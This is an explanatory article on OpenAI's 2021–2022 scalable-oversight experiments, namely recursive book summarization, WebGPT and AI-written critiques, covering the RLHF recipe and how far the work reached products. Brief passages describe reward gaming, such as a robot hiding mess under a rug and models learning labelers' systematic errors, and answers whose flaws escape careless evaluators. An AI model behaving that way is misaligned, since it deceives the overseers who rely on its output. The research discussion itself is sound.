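# OpenAI's scalable-oversight experiments of 2021 and 2022 and which of them reached products

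## What problem were the experiments meant to solve, and what counts as reaching a product?

In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI published three experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model accurate feedback on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. The term also covers methods for solving that problem. In the first experiment, a model summarized entire novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. Another model, WebGPT, searched the web and answered questions with quotations from the pages it found. In the last experiment, OpenAI trained models to write critiques, comments that point out a flaw in a text, so that human readers would miss fewer flaws. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months after the critique experiment. The public record is incomplete on how much of the earlier work went into ChatGPT and its successors, and how much OpenAI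 dropped.

### When nobody in the room has read the book

Suppose a company wants a model that summarizes novels, and hires people, called labelers, to judge its summaries. A labeler who hasn't read the novel compares two summaries of it. In one, the heroine sells the family house to pay her brother's debts. In the other, she keeps the house and turns him away. The labeler picks the second because it flows better, and training nudges the model toward prose that flows. If the heroine did sell the house, training has also rewarded the model for getting the plot wrong.

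The labeler could read the novel first, but this takes many hours. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. Together, this took more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks into which the researchers divided the work. Projects of this kind collect tens of thousands of judgments, so full readings quickly become too expensive.

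The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. A user could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training attempt. The designers therefore rely on a signal that is easier to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can do well on that signal by pushing the mess under the rug. Later writers put more emphasis on ability. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes the field as the supervision of models that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. OpenAI's three experiments mostly fit the earlier account, in which the main limit is time. A person with enough time can read a whole novel, and in the book experiment labelers who had done so rated the final summaries, which gave the researchers a way to check their quicker method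 of supervision.

Errors in human feedback can be systematic, and a model trained on that feedback can learn them. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on labelers' preferences among summaries. According to *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers had asked only for accuracy, the labelers preferred sentences copied whole from the source, and the models learned to copy. That problem was easy to see. In the paper on the critique experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worried about a harder case, in which a model's answers look fine to an evaluator who does not check carefully, and the flaws are systematic because they fit human biases.

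### The training recipe

A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can learn to repeat its labelers' mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to train models to summarize short Reddit posts, and the book-summarization and WebGPT teams both followed its procedure.

The researchers start with a model that has learned to predict text in general. Labelers write example outputs, called demonstrations, and the researchers train the model to imitate them, a step known as behavior cloning. For the Reddit posts, the examples were summaries that posters had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different choice of synonym. The model also learns to imitate the weak examples along with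 the good ones.

So labelers go on to a quicker job, comparing two outputs for the same input and choosing the better one. The researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it gives a single score, r, instead of text. The loss that training tries to reduce is, for each comparison,

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where "better" is the output that the labeler chose, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The σ term is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's actual choice. Take one summary with a score of 2.5 and another with 1.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that labelers will prefer the first summary 73% of the time. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler picks the other one, the loss is 1.31, and training moves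 the scores harder. Equal scores mean 50%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries.

The formula has no term for whether a summary matches the book. If labelers choose a fluent summary with the wrong plot over an accurate one 73% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the wrong summary one point higher.

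Next comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, in these papers) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The full reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r(output) − β log[p_new(output) / p_start(output)]

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the same output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one way of answering and keeps its outputs close to the kind that the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Wu and colleagues used a β of 0.02 for most runs. At that setting, if the model makes each of 100 tokens (word pieces) in a summary about 1.65 times likelier than before,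 the penalty is one point of reward. The model can therefore drift a good deal from its starting point when doing so raises its score enough to outweigh the penalty.

Best-of-n, also known as rejection sampling, uses the reward model with no further training. The language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used 4, 16 and 64 answers. The method requires extra computation for every question. It also has the same weakness as before, since picking the best of 64 answers by a flawed score tends to favor answers whose scores are too high.

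The three experiments used different methods. Wu and colleagues used behavior cloning and then reinforcement learning. The best WebGPT model combined behavior cloning with best-of-64 sampling. Saunders and colleagues trained their critique-writing models by behavior cloning alone.

Training on human comparisons worked very well for summaries of short posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. One should expect these agreement rates to fall when the text is a novel and labelers have only an afternoon to judge it.

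### Three proposals from 2018

Three papers from 2018 propose ways for models to help the labeler. All three proposals assume that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it, and that a model can do some of the checking.

The earliest was debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue against each other before a human judge. In the paper's example, one model recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to decide only the final point in dispute, without comparing everything about the two places. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question. The paper also offers an analogy from complexity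 theory. A judge with a limited (polynomial) amount of computing time can directly check answers to problems in the class NP, but with two perfect debaters the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe to be far larger. In the paper's one small experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier acting as the judge, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Research on debate continues, for instance in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

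In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together do a little better than the model alone. Researchers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, noted that this could suit documents too long for one person to read, because each subquestion may need only a small part of the text. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledged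 that these tests could not show whether people can split up real tasks, which was the part in doubt.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), written mostly at the rival laboratory DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues called their version recursive reward modeling. Researchers train a model on a task that people can judge, use it to help people judge another model on a harder task, and repeat the process with still harder tasks. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, they would first train assistants to outline the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. Each of those jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. Leike and colleagues warned that the list of things to check has to be complete, because training can push any unchecked aspect of the novel in an arbitrary direction. They also did not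 know whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones at the next level. They offered the scheme as a research agenda with no guarantee of success.

OpenAI's later experiments drew on these ideas to different degrees. Wu and colleagues describe the book-summarization work as a case of amplification with a fixed way of dividing the text, and also as a form of recursive reward modeling, since summaries of the parts help a person judge the summary of the whole. Saunders and colleagues cite all three proposals as sources for the idea of using AI to help human evaluators. WebGPT is less closely connected to them. Its quoted sources help labelers judge facts, but OpenAI's announcement mentioned debate only as a hoped-for remedy for models that cherry-pick sources. In August 2022, after all three experiments had been published, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* listed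 them together as work based on recursive reward modeling.

In an Alignment Forum thread, *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, a reader raised the possibility that the book paper was ordinary product research presented as safety work. Someone who wrote about the project as "we" replied that it was mainly "a first experiment in doing recursive oversight". That reply is informal and comes from an interested party. But the thread also contains an admission that the method would give worse summaries than training a model on whole books directly, which would make it an odd choice for a team that only wanted a good summarizer.

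### From September 2021 to November 2022

- 23 September 2021: OpenAI publishes the book experiment. In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) the company calls it the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.
- December 2021: OpenAI publishes WebGPT and describes it as a prototype.
- 13 June 2022: OpenAI publishes the critique experiment, with a summary in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).
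- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free to anyone with an account. The date is that of a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

### Four grades of reaching a product

Saying that a piece of research "went into ChatGPT" can mean different things, which the grades below separate. A deployed model is one that customers or the public can use, rather than one a company keeps for research.

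| Grade | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model released | OpenAI offered the experiment's own trained model to users | A release note or product page that names the model |
| Method or data reused | OpenAI trained a deployed model with the experiment's method or data | A statement from OpenAI that names the deployed model and what it took from the experiment |
| Design adopted | OpenAI built a product feature on the experiment's design | A statement from OpenAI that connects the two |
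| Resemblance only | A later feature works in a similar way | A comparison of the two, with no statement that connects them |

An experiment can receive more than one grade. "Method or data reused" is the easiest to give too freely, because the RLHF recipe is older than all three experiments. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it described training the model with demonstrations, ranked outputs, a reward model and reinforcement learning (OpenAI, 2022). This description shows that ChatGPT used the recipe, but not whether it used anything from the book-summarization, WebGPT or critique experiments.

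Shared staff are weak evidence too. Jacob Hilton, Christina Kim and John Schulman co-wrote the WebGPT paper and are listed in the acknowledgments of the ChatGPT announcement. They very likely carried something over, but we can't tell what from their names alone. Announced plans are stronger evidence. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* that it was beginning to integrate critique-writing models into its labeling work. This is OpenAI's own account of its work, but it describes only the start of that effort and names no deployed model that resulted.

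A product's resemblance to an experiment needs the most caution as evidence that one led to the other, because other people had similar ideas. Wu and colleagues cite earlier systems that summarized long documents in stages, so a later tool that works through a report chunk by chunk may not be based on their work. The Decoder's article on ChatGPT mentions Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that also learned from human feedback and could search the internet.

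If the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI used an experiment in a product, the experiment's status should be recorded as "unknown". OpenAI described ChatGPT's training in a few paragraphs of a product announcement, and its account of the methods named none of the three experiments. An account that short could easily leave out tools the labelers used, although it did mention that the trainers who wrote example conversations could see suggestions from a model. Claiming that OpenAI shelved an experiment also requires evidence, such as a statement that the work stopped, or an account of a model's training so detailed that it would have included the method.

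## How did a model learn to summarize whole books from people who had not read them?

In the book experiment, labelers never had to read more than a few pages to give feedback. At each stage, they wrote or compared summaries of only the text the model was given. To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues paid people to read 40 recent books in full.

### One novel in 220 pieces

GPT-3, the model used in the experiment, could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, including the summary it was writing. A novel of 100,000 words comes to about 133,000 tokens, some 65 times that limit. The researchers therefore wrote a fixed rule for dividing the text, so the model did not choose where to cut. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. If it is too long, a program cuts it into pieces of similar length, at chapter breaks or blank lines where it can, and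 applies the same rule to each piece.

This gives a tree of summarization tasks. The tasks at the bottom, called leaves, summarize passages of the book itself. Each task above them summarizes several summaries joined end to end, and the task at the top, called the root, produces the summary of the whole book. A task's height is the number of steps down to the farthest leaf below it, so leaves have height 0. Its depth is the number of steps up to the root, which has depth 0.

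The appendices of the paper give chunk sizes and length limits. For a 100,000-word novel they imply roughly this tree:

| Height | Tasks | Input to each task | Longest summary allowed | Most text passed upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | about 220 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 28,000 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10–13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | about 3,800 tokens |
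| 2 | 3 | up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens | about 1,150 tokens |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 3 summaries | 384 tokens | the final summary |

Wu and colleagues report averages of about 200 leaves and 20 tasks at height 1, so this novel is close to typical. A leaf is about a page and a half of print, and the final summary has at most about 290 words. These limits fit closely within GPT-3's context window. Thirteen full-length leaf summaries take up 1,664 tokens, and the new summary can add up to 192, for a total of 1,856.

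Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* describes an example from OpenAI's demonstration page, in which the model summarized *Romeo and Juliet*. The model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to seven totaling 692 words, and finally to one of 116 words. Because every summary has a known place in the tree, a reader who doubts a plot point can trace it back to the scene it came from.

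A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense by itself, so the model also received earlier summaries from the same depth, as many as would fit. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, it also had the summaries of pages 1 to 4. A leaf passage and its summary left room for about 1,300 tokens of earlier summaries, or ten full-length summaries covering about the previous fifteen pages. At higher levels there was much less room, because the summaries to be combined nearly filled the window. The researchers also tried supplying the preceding pages instead of their summaries, but the results were worse because so little of the raw text fitted.

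One model wrote the summaries at every level. The researchers first tried separate models for heights 0 and 1, but found that a single model did better. The tasks at different levels are very similar, since each consists of text to shorten and, usually, earlier summaries for context.

### What the labelers did

To collect a piece of feedback, the researchers ran their best current model on the lower tasks to produce the input for the task they wanted to train. A labeler read that input and either wrote a summary or compared summaries the model had written. Training then followed the usual RLHF procedure, with many rounds of reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

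OpenAI asked labelers to look for coverage of the important information, accuracy and coherence. At higher levels, a good summary also had to describe larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. Labelers judged each summary relative to its length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, they asked which made better use of its tokens, so that the model could not score higher simply by writing more.

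Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage, another 4 minutes to write a summary of it, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, which spread the reading time over three comparisons. In practice, each comparison took 1.8 minutes in total and each demonstration took 6.5, so comparisons were more than three times as fast to collect.

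Comparisons were faster to collect than demonstrations, so the researchers tested whether they improved the model as much. On leaf tasks, with a model of 6 billion parameters, training on 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations. Behavior cloning, which trains only on demonstrations, was reaching diminishing returns, while comparisons were still improving the model.

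Having labelers read whole books would have been far slower. Wu and colleagues estimated that the labeler time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books. This estimate covers only labeler time. The researchers thought that training a model on whole-book labels was probably infeasible with simple methods and did not try it, so the experiment does not directly compare the two approaches.

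### Training from the bottom up

The order of training mattered because the upper tasks depend on the lower ones. If the leaf summaries are gibberish, a labeler at the next level spends ten minutes judging a summary built from them. Training therefore began with the "first leaves", the 10 to 13 passages that open each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the task of combining them, which completed the "first subtree". Later, they sampled tasks from the full tree by choosing a depth at random and then a task at that depth. They moved to the next stage when they judged the model good enough.

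The first subtree covers only about the first twenty pages of a novel, so during the first two stages labelers gave feedback on summaries of books' openings and on combining a dozen summaries into one. By the end of the second stage, the model could already apply what it had learned to the rest of the tree.

During reinforcement learning, the model earned a separate reward for each summary. If a leaf summary left out a murder and this ruined the final summary, the final summary's low reward did not lower the leaf's. The researchers trained the model this way because their data consisted of judgments on single tasks. For a similar reason, labelers judged each summary only against the task's direct input. A labeler at height 2 compared a summary with the handful of summaries below it, never with the hundred or so pages they covered.

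Wu and colleagues liked an alternative in which labelers would judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book. Labelers would use the lower-level summaries as an aid and return to the text when those summaries were confusing or contradictory. A reward model trained on these judgments would score how well a summary captured the text, which was what the researchers cared about. They left this approach for later because GPT-3's context window was too small and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' job harder.

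### Forty books from 2020

GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of fiction and drew on it when summarizing. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, the summary still called the villain Voldemort. To make the main test fair, they used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, all too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. When they compared two model summaries, they agreed on which was better nearly 80% of the time.

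The researchers tested three models at each of two sizes, 175 billion and 6 billion parameters. One was trained by behavior cloning alone, one by reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and one by reinforcement learning on the full tree. Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, which OpenAI said was about the average for summaries written by people, and over 15% scored 5. Most scored lower, and the model's average was far below the human average.

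Reinforcement learning clearly helped the larger model. The paper includes summaries of *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash. One, by the model trained with reinforcement learning, follows the boy from the crash to his visit to the site years later. The researchers picked it because it had scored 6. Another, by the behavior-cloned model and chosen at random, repeatedly says he is famous because he was pulled from the wreckage. It scored 1. Choosing the examples this way exaggerates the difference, but the model trained with reinforcement learning also had the higher average rating. The smaller models improved less.

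The models summarized nonfiction better than novels. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but five of those were among the seven books whose summaries had the highest average ratings. The researchers had expected novels to be harder when they chose to train on them.

The researchers also ran quicker checks on two existing benchmarks. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the 175-billion-parameter models beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-3's training data included some of the BookSum texts. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, they gave a separate question-answering model the summaries instead of the full text. Its best score on one measure was about 22, compared with 32 for the strongest earlier system, and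 OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning of better earlier results. A result in the paper's appendix casts more doubt on this benchmark: GPT-3 set a record on most of the measures when it answered without a summary, presumably because it had memorized the stories.

Wu and colleagues advised against deploying the models anywhere that needs highly accurate summaries.

### How approved parts add up to a poor whole

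Labelers rated the full-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries at any single level. Small errors can produce such a gap, because a fact in the 100,000-word novel has to survive four rounds of summarizing to reach the final summary. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each round reports a fact correctly 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that no later round repairs an earlier mistake. A labeler who checks a ten-fact summary at any one level will find it flawless 60% of the time. But each fact in the final summary has only an 81% chance of matching the book, and the chance that all ten match is about 13%. People could therefore approve most of the steps and still get an unreliable result.

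The researchers give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage somebody asks the heroine for her hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. The model, which had only the passage and some earlier summaries, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. When the summary one level up repeats the marriage proposal, the instructions say the labeler should mark it as accurate because it matches the input. Even a careful labeler can't catch the mistake, because the input at that level no longer contains the evidence.

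The same thing happens with omissions. If twelve leaf summaries leave out a detail that turns out to identify the murderer, the summary above them can summarize its input perfectly and still miss the point of the book.

Labelers who had read the books most often complained that the model mixed up the characters. The paper prints a summary of *In an Instant* by Suzanne Redfearn, a novel in which a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. The model's summary never mentions Finn. In it, her best friend Mo dies in the crash instead, then attends a wedding two paragraphs later. Finn narrates the novel, so many passages probably don't name her, and each piece of the summary may have looked plausible beside its source passage. The people who had read the book gave the summary a 2. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for errors in summaries of novels, still tests for such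 mistakes, with separate categories for swapped characters and for invented or altered relationships.

Even the better summaries often read like lists of events. The model had trouble picking out what mattered, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention that he had been president. It also gave too much space to the early parts of a book and handled flashbacks badly. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reinforcement learning at the top of the tree could in theory have made the summaries more coherent. Recursion may not have been the main cause of the incoherence. *BooookScore* (2023), a later study of language models' book summaries, found that merging summaries in stages gave more coherent results than updating one running summary, though with less detail.

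The experiment went worst when training reached the top of the tree. The model trained on the full tree did about as well on whole books as the one trained on the first subtree. The last 175-billion-parameter model, trained on still more full-tree data, was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had seen this decline in their own checks before the final test and had already decided to use the earlier model for the remaining results.

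Training was difficult partly because the model kept changing its own inputs. If the researchers trained it to combine leaf summaries and then improved it further, it would write different leaf summaries, and the combining task would no longer quite match the one it was trained on. The researchers call this auto-induced distributional shift. It affects every level above the leaves and grows toward the top, where the inputs have passed through more rounds of the model's own summarizing. The researchers did not measure the effect systematically, but they noticed that further training on leaves usually improved the ratings at height 1, which suggests that better inputs helped more than extra training at combining them.

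An appendix gives other possible reasons. The researchers had not tuned the settings of the large models much, because of the cost. The summaries labelers worked from got worse toward the top of the tree, and labelers agreed less when their input was less coherent, so the labels became noisier. Only about a third of the tasks during reinforcement learning on the full tree were leaves, although leaves are by far the most common task when the model summarizes a real book. The last model was worse at every height, whereas this imbalance might explain a model that had improved at the top and declined at the bottom. The researchers had no good explanation for the decline at every height and could not rule out a programming error or bad luck.

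These results matter more for scalable oversight than for summarization. Recursive reward modeling worked at height 1, where labelers who had read only leaf summaries could judge a summary of a chapter's worth of text. The model trained on their judgments produced passable summaries of entire books. Labels from greater heights, which relied on several rounds of model assistance, brought no measurable gain. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model can generalize from supervised parts to an unsupervised whole, but it provides little evidence that people can supervise the whole through several layers of model-written help.

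### Which tasks can people take apart?

Better training might have fixed some of these problems, but others may come from dividing the book at all. Wu and colleagues mention small details, scattered over many chapters, that together show love or resentment growing between two people. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost even if every summary is excellent. Mystery novels cause a similar problem because early details become important only at the end.

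Plenty of work divides well, such as work on an assembly line. Decomposition is harder to use as a general method of oversight, because a single important piece that nobody can split or judge in isolation may spoil the result. The researchers considered letting a model learn how to divide each task, but they doubted that this would solve everything and said that which tasks are suitable was an open question.

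OpenAI's researchers cited an experiment, run with people alone, in which the research organization Ought (2020) asked participants to judge claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews without reading the reviews. Someone who had read a review wrote a claim about it, broke the claim into supporting subclaims, and attached short quotations. A second reader added quotations meant to rebut the claim. Each judge then saw one step of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step looked sound. Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With cutoffs chosen after the fact to keep errors rare, the judges accepted 10 true claims and one false one. With a more ordinary cutoff, they accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones.

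One of the false claims was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but he or she meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks in the full review made this clear, such as one about a college graduate, but no short quotation could show it. The mistake is much like the one about the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*, though the review was only about a page long. Ought also found that judges overlooked missing evidence and that many single steps were still too complicated. It expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help, but had not tested either.

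A later analysis separates the possible causes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, define the fidelity of a system that works in chunks as its score divided by the ideal score, and split that into three factors:

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

The first factor is the share of the ideal score that remains if the model handles every chunk perfectly and merges the results in the best possible way. The second is the share that remains when an imperfect model does the merging. The third is the share that remains when the chunk results also contain mistakes. If each factor is 0.9, the system keeps about 73% of the ideal score. A better model can raise the second and third factors but not the first, which sets a ceiling for any system that divides the text in the same way.

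In their tests on texts of 128,000 tokens, with GPT-4o and other models of that period, working in chunks improved summarization and question answering. It did not help models identify which character in a long script was speaking under a masked name, because the clues were spread over the whole text. The researchers could not observe the factors directly, so they estimated them from how scores changed with chunk size. They also scored the summaries by ROUGE, which would hardly penalize an error such as a dead character appearing at a wedding. Their finding that summarization works well in chunks is in tension with the complaints of labelers who had read the books, and those labelers were checking something closer to what a reader wants than ROUGE measures.

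How much is lost by dividing a task also depends on what the result is for. A plot summary may leave out a minor detail that answers a question. Wu and colleagues tried adding the question to the instructions at every step of the tree, so that each summary would keep whatever bore on the answer. In a sample of 100 NarrativeQA questions, the final summaries gave the correct answer to 29, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the model has to go through the entire book again for each new question.

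Researchers who divide work among AI agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task, have run into the same limits. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. In financial analysis, where the parts are fairly separate, the best team arrangement improved on a single agent by 80.8%. In a planning game, where each step depends on earlier ones, the worst arrangement scored 70% lower than a single agent. By the paper's measure, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work. *MiroFlow* (2026) describes how this can happen. One agent drew a wrong conclusion from a low-resolution image, and the next agent accepted it, lacking the details needed to check it, just like a labeler at height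 2 without the book.

Giving the upper levels access to the source should therefore help, as Wu and colleagues suspected when they described their untried alternative. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a version of this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models on legal documents and on books published after 2022. They found that summarizing in stages can amplify invented details, and that adding source passages to the merging steps made the summaries more faithful. The method that most often scored best kept the intermediate summaries and added key source sentences as evidence. Replacing the summaries with source passages scored even higher on some automatic measures, but those measures check a summary against the source and so may favor text that stays close to its wording. Ou and Lapata did not give human judges the same access to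 the source, so they did not test the part of the alternative that concerned oversight.

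## What became of recursive summarization?

OpenAI appears never to have released the book summarizer. Its September 2021 announcement included sample summaries and a web page for tracing them back to the text, but no way for readers to run the model on their own books. The company presented the project as a test of how models could help people evaluate other models, and promised more research into better kinds of help.

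OpenAI's later model lists don't include a book summarizer either. Before retiring its GPT-3-era completion models in January 2024, OpenAI published a table of them and their replacements. It lists four base models and eight versions trained to follow instructions, but no book summarizer, though it would omit any model withdrawn before the company drew it up. OpenAI's *All models*, a catalog of current and retired models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, has no book summarizer either, but this is weak evidence about 2021 and 2022 because the catalog leaves out the original GPT-3 line. The retirement notices from October 2024 to July 2026 in OpenAI's *Deprecations* don't mention one. These lists cover models open to developers generally, so they would not show a private trial with a few customers.

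What happened to the training data is harder to establish. OpenAI could have used the labelers' summaries and comparisons to help train a general model without releasing the summarizer. None of the company's model lists, release posts and developer guides cited here links that data, or the training method, to a deployed model. Product pages seldom list training data, so the right entry under "Method or data reused" is "unknown".

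### Advice for developers

The strongest link between the book experiment and OpenAI's products is a guide for developers who build on its models. In it, OpenAI explained how to summarize a document too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. As in the 2021 experiment, the developer has the model summarize each section and then summarize the summaries, and can supply a running summary of the earlier text as context. OpenAI added that its earlier research had used variants of GPT-3 to study how well this works for books, plainly a reference to the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

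The guide survives in an undated copy on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen. It directs readers without GPT-4 to a waitlist, which suggests it was written in 2023. It was public by 16 December 2023, when *Prompt Engineering* (Price, 2023) drew librarians' attention to it.

The connection is well supported, because OpenAI credits the research. But the company was recommending a procedure that customers would have to program themselves, using general models that it is not known to have trained for the purpose. The procedure did not include the human feedback that was the point of the 2021 experiment. The link therefore falls just short of "Design adopted", which requires a feature that OpenAI built.

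OpenAI also published example code in a notebook called *Summarizing Long Documents*. Timestamps in a mirrored copy show that someone ran it in April 2024. Its "summarize_recursively" option, which is off by default, has a misleading name for anyone who knows the 2021 work. With the option on, the program gives the model all its earlier summaries along with the next chunk of text, and at the end it joins the chunk summaries. The code thus has the running context of the book experiment but no tree, since no step summarizes the summaries.

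The notebook was also meant for a different problem. Its sample text, a Wikipedia article on artificial intelligence, is nearly 15,000 tokens long, and GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the example, could take in 128,000. The article would have fitted easily. The trouble was that models tend to write short summaries however long the document is, and cutting the text into more pieces produces more detail. The program sets the number of pieces as follows, rounding down:

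pieces = 1 + detail × (maximum − 1)

The developer chooses a level of detail between 0 and 1, which sets how many pieces the program splits the text into. At 1, the program limits each piece to 500 tokens, which gives about 30 pieces for this article. A setting of 0.25 gives about eight. The summary at full detail was nearly 25 times as long as the one at zero. The notebook does not cite the 2021 paper, so its grade is "Resemblance only".

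By mid-2026 OpenAI had dropped the advice about books from its developer guide. A later version of the guide, *Prompt engineering*, contains neither the procedure nor the reference to earlier research. Its section on context windows lists sizes from the low hundred thousands of tokens to one million.

### Room for the whole book

OpenAI divided novels into sections in 2021 because GPT-3 couldn't take in a whole book and labelers couldn't spend 12 hours reading one. Longer context windows later removed the first problem.

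Context windows did not grow steadily. GPT-4.1 had a larger window in April 2025 than GPT-5.2 had that December. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* gives GPT-5.2's window as 400,000 tokens. *OpenAI models* (Guinness, 2026) shows that by November 2026 a window of about a million tokens was standard across the main GPT-6 models. The exact figure for the latest flagship comes from OpenAI's *Compare models*. The last column below uses the 100,000-word novel from the earlier example, which is about 133,000 tokens.

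| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | Space the novel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as used for the book experiment | 2021 | 2,048 | 65 windows |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 13% of one window |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 400,000 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | early 2026 | 1 million | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1,050,000 | 13% |

The window has to hold the model's output as well as the book. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's input limit as 922,000 tokens, which leaves space for 128,000 tokens of output. Six novels of this length would fit in one request. OpenAI's *Models* lists a price of 10 cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, which has a window of the same size, so the novel costs a little over one cent as input.

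For longer books, price can still be a reason to divide the text. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, but OpenAI doubles the rate for the full request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A book of 300,000 tokens would cost $6 to read in one request, or $3 in two halves plus a small amount to merge the results.

Wu and colleagues had considered replacing the tree with a single model, trained to produce the tree's final summaries directly from the books, a technique called distillation. The model would have needed a very large context window, which would have complicated the work. They also expected it to save little computation in use, since most of the computation went into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree.

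A model that can accept a whole book as input may still read it poorly. In prompting advice from December 2025, OpenAI (2025) suggested that developers have the model briefly outline the relevant sections first when the input exceeds roughly 10,000 tokens. The company said this reduced "lost in the scroll" errors and improved recall. The outline serves part of the purpose that chapter summaries served in 2021, but within a single call.

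### Compaction and recursive calls

Some tasks are too long even for the new context windows. A coding model that works for a day fills its window with the files it reads, the results of the tests it runs and its own reasoning. The 2023 developer guide had already suggested that, in long conversations, the model summarize the earlier turns once the text reaches a set length and continue from the summary.

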